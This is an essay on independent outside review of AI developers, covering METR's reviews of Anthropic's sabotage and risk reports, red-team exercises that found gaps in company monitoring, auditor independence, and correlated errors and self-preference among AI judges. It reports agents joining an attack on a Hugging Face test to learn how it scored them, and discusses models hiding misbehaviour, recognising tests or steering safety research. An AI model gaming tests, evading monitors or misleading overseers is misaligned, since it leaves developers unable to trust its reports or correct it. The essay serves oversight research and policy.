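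METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. An earlier version of its review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, and the final version listed 12, three of them significant. METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 might have learned to misbehave or to recognize tests without noticeable reasoning in its chain of thought. METR thought this was unlikely to matter much, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

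Anthropic handled the confidential material unusually openly, giving METR both the redacted and unredacted reports and asking it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR found the cuts small, clearly marked and justified on balance. Because of a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also checked METR's review before publication, but made no changes. In a similar case that August, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had left out of its public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, such as details of OpenAI's assurances and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions.

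### A sound conclusion with poor evidence

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed an unredacted version dated 11 February 2026 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it considered several supporting claims weak. Some minor misbehavior had escaped Anthropic's alignment tests, which suggested that the tests might have missed other things. METR also wrote that it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March.

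METR could use evidence from the weeks after Opus 4.6 was released only because it was reviewing a decision that Anthropic had already made. Whoever approved the release could not have had that evidence.

METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could considerably speed up research well before automating it completely.

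METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since the release, including the results of METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

Anyone who judged Anthropic's analysts only by their conclusion would have found no fault with their work. The same could happen with an AI system that writes safety reports. If most models are safe, a system that approves every model will build up an excellent record even if its reasoning is poor. A developer that wants to defer to such a system because of its record also needs someone to examine its arguments, as METR did here.

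This review also shows that checking a report for redactions can miss evidence that was never published. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report contained no specific cuts that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on Anthropic's unpublished internal tests and surveys. METR saw some of this material and did not assess whether Anthropic should have withheld it.

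### Testing the monitors and investigating an attack

Outside reviewers have tested AI companies' monitoring systems by trying to get past them, rather than relying on the companies' claims. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic measure how well its monitors work. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had also found new weaknesses in a three-week exercise at OpenAI. These exercises show that a determined attacker can find gaps, but they don't measure what share of ordinary faults the monitors miss.

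METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and examine unpublished evidence. Each company received a private report and decided which of its unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control. METR stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the public report noted otherwise.

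The Hugging Face attack needed an investigation rather than a review, because OpenAI had already admitted that its models were responsible. On 26 August, six weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack, METR published a brief independent study of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Redwood Research and OpenAI also published reports that day, according to Fortune. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to understand how the test scored them rather than to steal the answers.

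That answer is more credible from outsiders than it would have been from OpenAI alone. This kind of investigation comes too late to prevent the harm it examines, but it may help prevent similar harm in the future.

### The August 2026 risk report

On 14 August Anthropic published a new 186-page risk report. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

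METR reviewed the two sections separately. In the section on automated research, it disputed Anthropic's description of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A reader with only the public version could not have discovered this, but METR also had a private version and other unpublished data.

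These reviews took a long time to appear:

| Anthropic's document | Date | METR's review | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, Opus 4 and 4.1 | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | None |
| Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 days |
| Risk report, automated research | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | More than two months |
| Risk report, misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 days |
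| Risk report, automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 days |

A review that takes 83 days can arrive when Anthropic's next risk report is nearly due, and the models change in the meantime. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists two unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between August and October. The pilot review avoided the delay only because METR had started ten weeks before publication. A developer that wanted an outside opinion before deciding to rely on a new model would have to wait for the review or give reviewers access during training, which embedded evaluators might have.

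### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

In its largest project at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. It published the results on 5 November alongside its last review. The results matter for deference because faster research leaves people less time to check each model.

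In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it could see. METR had test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. It also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

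METR's main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgment was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

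The range is wider partly because the index covers work that is easy to grade, and progress on messier tasks might be slower. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the change. But METR could have underestimated the acceleration if AI was taking over more research tasks as the study went on.

Access to unreleased models affected METR's estimate. It was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model because it included newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the reviewers were evidently not just confirming what they already believed.

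METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae reports that it considered this number very uncertain. Anthropic's staff thought AI helped them far more than that. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company proportionally faster.

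The 80% figure matters for Anthropic's automated-research threshold, which a developer can reach if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, then by this rough calculation AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. The ends of the confidence interval give a range of 1.4 to 2.4 times. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends heavily on how one reads "plausibly".

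Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. Although METR could supply the measurement, Anthropic still decided what it meant under the company's own rules.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to cut any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, describe its access and disclose whether its findings depended on the removed material.

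The effect is clearest in the analysis of bottlenecks, the shortages or limits that might slow research. METR saw no evidence that computing power, data or progress in methods would be a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding had changed several times during the project. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can see METR's conclusion and its doubts but can't check the reasoning.

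METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Another competent team might therefore have interpreted it differently, but no other team can try because the evidence has been removed.

McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He said METR had "complete independence" to reach its conclusions, and he accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and argued that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, while continuing to weigh the costs and benefits.

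The roadmap argument is a good reason to withhold specific research methods, but it doesn't rule out showing them to a second group of reviewers or to government officials. thezvi suggests that Congress should want the full report and subpoena Anthropic. However, more readers would mean more places from which secrets could leak. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information.

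NDTV identifies McCandlish as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, one of the two officials who must approve each risk report. He was also defending the decision to withhold evidence that outsiders could use to question those reports. He may be right about the redactions, but the public can judge them only from Anthropic's statements and METR's description.

A year earlier, METR could examine Anthropic's cuts and tell readers that they were reasonable. In November 2026 it saw much more sensitive material, but less of what mattered reached readers. Deeper access can improve a reviewer's judgment but make that judgment harder for anyone else to check, so whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much people trust the reviewer.

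### What changes when the claim is about deference

Suppose the executive asks METR to review her plan to rely on the current model's judgments about its successor. METR's earlier reviews would help identify the questions to ask, but two of the reasons it gave for accepting Anthropic's conclusions would no longer help her.

One argument for Opus 4.6's safety was that the model wasn't capable enough to carry out or hide complicated sabotage. That argument doesn't apply to a model good enough to judge its successor. The other was that people had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. But an AI safety reviewer with a serious blind spot could work for months without causing one, because the harm would come from a later model that it had wrongly approved. METR would need more direct evidence of how well the model judges, such as its results on cases where testers already knew the answer.

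The review would also have to cover the model's influence on which questions people ask. In 2025 METR criticized Anthropic for focusing on whether a model could sabotage particular experiments and paying too little attention to whether it could steer the direction of safety work. An AI system could run every test correctly and still do damage by persuading researchers that a danger wasn't worth testing for.

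Even if METR advised against the plan, the executive could go ahead. None of these reviews gave METR the power to delay a release or a training run. The reviews led to changes in Anthropic's reports, and a company that ignored a damning public review might lose customers, staff or investors. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusions about Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, so those cases don't show whether Anthropic would have withdrawn a model on METR's advice.

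## How should outside reviewers be chosen, paid and empowered?

Before the executive can get an outside opinion on her plan to defer to the current model, somebody has to choose and pay the reviewers, and decide what they may see and when, what they may publish, and what happens if they conclude that the plan is unsafe.

### The arrangements of late 2026

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that six days later Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over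 five years. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow deployment decisions and speak directly to employees.

OpenAI divided the work among four organizations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether selected models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training to help OpenAI debug and align them.

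On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", according to CNBC (2026), but it is voluntary. It doesn't settle how to fund the reviewers, what access to give them or whom they should report to.

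Three state laws are more detailed. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risk. But the enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to use one. A companion law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

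Illinois goes further with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's safety requirements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Access | What others see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Still under discussion in October |
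| OpenAI's four agreements | OpenAI | Unclear, though METR takes no company money | Internal models, code, training data and monitoring systems, as needed | Reviewers' reports, with OpenAI's redactions |
| White House Accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| SB 813 | The company, if it wants a review | The company may | Not specified | A yearly report on the reviewer's methods |
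| AB 1405 | The company | The company may | Not specified, but the auditor must list gaps | The report goes to the company |
| SB 315 | The company | The company may | Everything reasonably necessary | A redacted report within 30 days |

In every row, the company chooses its own reviewer. Nothing in the three laws or in Anthropic's or OpenAI's announcements requires a company to delay a decision after a negative finding.

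### Who chooses and who pays

The best evidence on company-chosen auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state regulator at 473 plants. Of these, 240 kept the usual system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians then measured emissions again at a random sample of these 233 plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

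Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Even if every violation they reported was real, the auditors missed nearly nine in ten violators. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit, and the plants they audited cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more accurately under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

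The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. An auditor who shades a judgment about AI alignment is also less likely to be caught than one who misreports a chimney's emissions. A technician can measure the chimney again, but no comparable instrument exists for checking whether an AI system is a good judge of its successor.

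The laws in California and Illinois forbid companies to make an auditor's pay depend on the findings. That rule is necessary but weak, because a company that dislikes the findings can hire a different auditor the following year. A Gujarat plant could do this without writing any condition into a contract, and an AI company could do it under either state's law.

Reviewers face a further conflict of interest when they do other business with the company they review. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit.

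On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on embedded evaluators. They wanted evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, the evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and no payment should depend on the findings.

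Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) adds that the group promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Accenture would be judging a product it helps to sell, though it may still do careful work.

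State law may not prevent this. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but it is unclear from the law's definitions whether a joint business group counts. AB 1405 is broader and excludes any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. But it applies only to audits of the controls that state law requires, so it may not cover a voluntary alignment review.

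AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating systems they materially helped to develop. By that standard, Goodfire could help OpenAI align a model, but someone else should judge whether the model was aligned.

Refusing payment removes only part of a reviewer's conflict of interest, because a reviewer who needs a company's invitation to do its work still has something to lose by publishing bad news. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it told readers that its free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

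Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a central fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. This resembles the Gujarat reform. Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and that it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent. Urgency explains why Anthropic is paying at first, but not why it also had to choose the firm.

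Government could also do the reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that there are only about five leading developers, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But a government that wanted a particular model released might pressure its own team. A fund with several approved reviewers is harder for one office to control, provided that neither the companies nor the officials choose which reviewer handles each case.

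### What reviewers see and whom they can talk to

SB 315 requires a company to give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The company may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict their notes. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but an auditor without notes will struggle to compare documents hundreds of pages long.

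Outsiders reviewing the executive's plan would need to know how the developer trained both models, where the current model's earlier judgments were wrong, and what people had checked for themselves. Documents may not contain all of this. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic corrected its account of its own training only after METR pressed for details. Reviewers therefore need to talk to employees, and the employees need to know they are allowed to answer.

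Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of three employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. A spokesperson said the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account, and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to working with them.

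The public evidence doesn't establish which account is right, and both could be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. The contract could prevent much of this uncertainty by listing the subjects that staff may discuss with reviewers and protecting staff who discuss them. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report the auditor's misconduct, but those protections don't cover staff at the AI company who talk to the auditor.

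Developers also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes two precautions under discussion: having company employees observe embedded teams as they work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Barring evaluators from working at two companies protects secrets but somewhat reduces the supply of reviewers. Having employees observe could defeat the purpose of interviews, because an employee is less likely to admit a serious mistake in front of a colleague sent to watch.

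### When the review happens

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

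Embedded evaluators could avoid a rushed review by starting while the model is still being trained. An annual audit like the one in Illinois may come after the developer has already replaced the model.

A deference decision is easier to schedule than the review of a single release, because people can keep checking successors themselves until the developer decides. Waiting four weeks for a proper review is reasonable when the permission may last a year. The permission should lapse if the developer substantially changes the reviewing model, since outsiders would have examined a different system.

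### What reviewers may publish

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

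Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. If Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as new, it would need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

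A right to redact secrets from a review differs from a right to approve its conclusions, but the difference shrinks when the secrets are the evidence for those conclusions, as in METR's November study. A second reviewer, or an official with clearance, could read the removed passages and state publicly whether they support the published text.

Illinois requires a developer to publish its auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but the developer may first redact trade secrets and security details. The state also receives the redacted copy. If officials ask for more access, the developer may still make the same redactions.

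California's two laws require even less publication. An auditor under AB 1405 reports to the company and must describe anything it couldn't assess and any material gaps in its access. Outsiders would find this among the most useful parts of the report, but the law doesn't require the company to publish it. Organizations designated under SB 813 send the legislature a yearly account of their methods and funding, but it need not include what they found at any company.

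### What a negative finding should do

If reviewers conclude that the current model is a poor judge of its successors, the executive could be free to ignore them, required to answer them publicly before going ahead, or required to wait until they are satisfied. Ignoring them would waste much of their work. Requiring a public answer is better, but a company under pressure can quickly write a plausible one.

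The usual objection to giving outsiders a veto, that blocking a useful product is costly, is weaker when the veto covers only deference to the model. If reviewers reject the executive's plan, she may still release the successor once her staff have repeated the important tests and reached their own view. A mistaken rejection therefore mostly takes up staff time. The harm is greater if the company no longer has enough people who can do the work, but by then it already depends on the model without any review.

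The rule for combining reviewers' opinions also matters, as it did for the five developers considered earlier. If three independent reviewers each err 10% of the time in either direction, and a single objection stops a plan, they will stop 27% of sound plans and let through 0.1% of unsound ones. If two objections are required, both figures are 2.8%. The single-objection rule is probably worth the extra rejections when wrongly stopping a sound plan does this little harm.

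A developer could bind itself to such a rule by contract without waiting for legislation. A deadline for the reviewers would stop them from blocking a plan by inaction, but it has to be realistic. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized a federal proposal under which a developer could release its model if the government's testers ran out of time. That proposal would reward a company for handing over evidence slowly. It would be better to start the review period only once the reviewers have what they asked for.

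### How thorough a review has to be

Two reviewers can both report that they found no serious problem after doing very different amounts of work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on standards for auditing AI companies, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, the lowest level covers audits of particular systems within a limited time, and the highest requires continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all leading developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

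The scale measures how much confidence a review can support, not whether its result was good. A company could receive a bad report at the second level and a good one at the first. Brundage and colleagues' attention to deception is especially relevant to a deference decision, but the executive has to consider both that the company could mislead the auditor and that the model could mislead the company. Even an honest company might pass along false evidence that its model had produced.

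AEF-1 is more modest. It sets minimum working conditions and has evaluators disclose the circumstances of each review and any conflicts of interest. It is the reason outsiders know that SecureBio had only four days. Such disclosure is easy enough to require now, while the higher assurance levels will take time to develop.

SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the audit tests compliance with the law, including whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. If that framework allowed an executive to accept a report written by the current model, an auditor could truthfully certify that the executive had followed the procedure. The audit would be more useful if frameworks had to specify who may make a safety judgment and on what evidence.

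### Whether reviews give companies cover

Some critics fear that outside evaluations mainly help companies look safe. The Gujarat audits did this for polluters by officially reporting most violators as compliant. An AI company that chooses the reviewer, the questions and the time allowed could get a similarly misleading report even if nobody lied.

Even a careful review can reassure people more than it should. METR considered whether Claude Opus 5.5 could accelerate AI research, and stated that its summary did not assess the model's alignment. Someone who heard only that METR had evaluated the model could easily think that METR had assessed its alignment. The science of testing models is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test.

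Legislators can limit how much protection a company gets from a favorable review. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have required courts to presume, unless shown otherwise, that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. In the enacted version, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case, so the developer still has a reason to worry about what the auditor missed.

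This objection is a strong argument against weak reviews, but it doesn't justify having no reviews. Without outside reviewers, the public would have only the company's account, which would be at least as flattering as a weak review. In Gujarat, changing how auditors were chosen and paid turned misleading audits into informative ones within two years. A review gives a company much less cover if someone else picks the reviewer and the limits of the work appear on the first page.

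### Whether there are enough reviewers

Most people who understand the latest models work for the companies that build them (Fortune, 2026). METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". Independence rules further shrink the pool of reviewers. Under AB 1405, an auditor may not assign anyone to review work for which that person had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. But the legislature dropped a proposed 12-month ban on joining the company after an audit, so an auditor may now take a job there the day after finishing. That makes recruitment easier, but it could make the auditor reluctant to offend a future employer.

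The shortage is a strong argument against requiring a deep review of every release, but a weaker one against requiring it for deference decisions, which should be much rarer. Suppose five developers each make two such decisions a year, and each review takes four people ten weeks, about as long as METR's pilot. That is 400 person-weeks a year, or roughly nine people working full time. Having a second team repeat every review would raise that to about 18. Even if the true figure were twice as high, an organization somewhat smaller than METR could do all the reviews if its staff had the right skills.

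A small pool of qualified reviewers limits random assignment. If only three organizations were qualified and one had ties to the developer, a lottery would choose between the other two. Central payment and guaranteed access would still help, because neither requires a large pool.

Outside reviewers have started to attract funding. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would have government license reviewers, which Fortune argues would create a market for their work. Andrew Freedman, whose policy nonprofit Fathom helped to draft the bill, warns that without government oversight, reviewers who depend on AI companies for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom has an interest in the model it promotes, but Gujarat's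 auditors behaved much as Freedman describes.

New funding can't produce experienced reviewers in a few months. Until there are more of them, reviewers will be tempted to have AI systems read the evidence, particularly at companies whose agents produce tens of millions of transcripts a week.

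## What is an independent review worth when the reviewers also rely on AI?

If outside reviewers use AI systems to read the evidence for the executive's plan, they can miss whatever those systems miss. Their review adds little if those systems make the same mistakes as the ones the executive used.

### Where reviewers use AI, and whose AI it is

A reviewer can use AI to write test scenarios, grade the answers, read transcripts and summarize the findings. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its automated monitors for catching models that cheat or deliberately underperform in its tests. METR was also exploring whether AI could analyze the transcripts of coding agents to estimate how much the agents speed up research. It was considering tools like Petri to study how models tend to behave. In Petri, one AI model probes another and a judge model scores the result. Anthropic developed Petri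 and made it freely available, so reviewers can inspect and change it. But reviewers who used it unmodified would mostly look for problems Anthropic had already thought of.

Reviewers also depend on the companies for the models. Even METR uses AI companies' products for free, and a company that supplies credits can affect how many tests a reviewer can run.

Confidentiality could make reviewers even more dependent. A developer is unlikely to let outsiders send its secret transcripts to a competitor's servers, so an evaluator working inside Anthropic might have to read them with Claude. In the executive's case, the current model could end up reading the transcripts of its own tests.

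### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a share p². The correlation ρ measures how much their misses coincide. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two miss exactly the same faults. The share of faults that gets past both is

joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. The results below assume that each checker misses 10% of faults.

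| Correlation ρ | Faults that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when some hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams each write a version of a program and following the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification, without cooperating. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs.

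Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and several students went wrong in the same places even though they hadn't copied each other.

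### How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models' wrong answers matched more often, even across developers. Some of these matches may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that correctly answered a wrongly marked question would count as sharing an error.

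Voting does little to correct shared mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote often went to a popular wrong answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation directly. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 examples that 100 people each had also labeled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

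effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the nine models, this gives about 2.2 effective votes. At the same correlation, adding more models could not raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) also found about two effective votes in a panel of 32 models.

If two checkers each missed 10% of faults and their errors had a correlation of 0.39, both would miss the same 4.5% of faults, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. But Kohli's models were wrong about 30% of the time, on sentences that people often disagree about, so the correlation could be quite different for a task like spotting sabotage in a transcript. Kohli also estimates that comparable panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That comparison favors people, because the answer key was the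 majority view of the same human labelers.

### Models that grade their own work

A reviewer who used the current model to check its own tests would also risk the model favouring its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade answers against criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, a model could be over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if it had written the answer itself. On a set of coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own answers, though it made few errors overall, grading 97% of those criteria correctly.

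This may not be favoritism, because a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it the same way when grading. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by comparing how a model judged its own wrong answer with how it judged another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant. In many of the others, the model was apparently just unsure on hard questions.

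Both explanations give reason to doubt a reviewer, but they call for different remedies. Hiding who wrote an answer might stop favoritism, but it can't correct a misunderstanding. The evidence on hiding authorship is mixed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when the judge didn't know the author, and that labeling an answer as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had written it. In a medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, even when the models weren't told which answers were theirs.

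Reviewers should hide authorship anyway, because it takes almost no effort, and should use a new session for grading. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own actions as safer and more correct than identical content with no sign of who produced it. It reports the strongest effect when a model acts and rates the action in the same turn.

Choosing a different judge doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

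### How sound results can add up to a false conclusion

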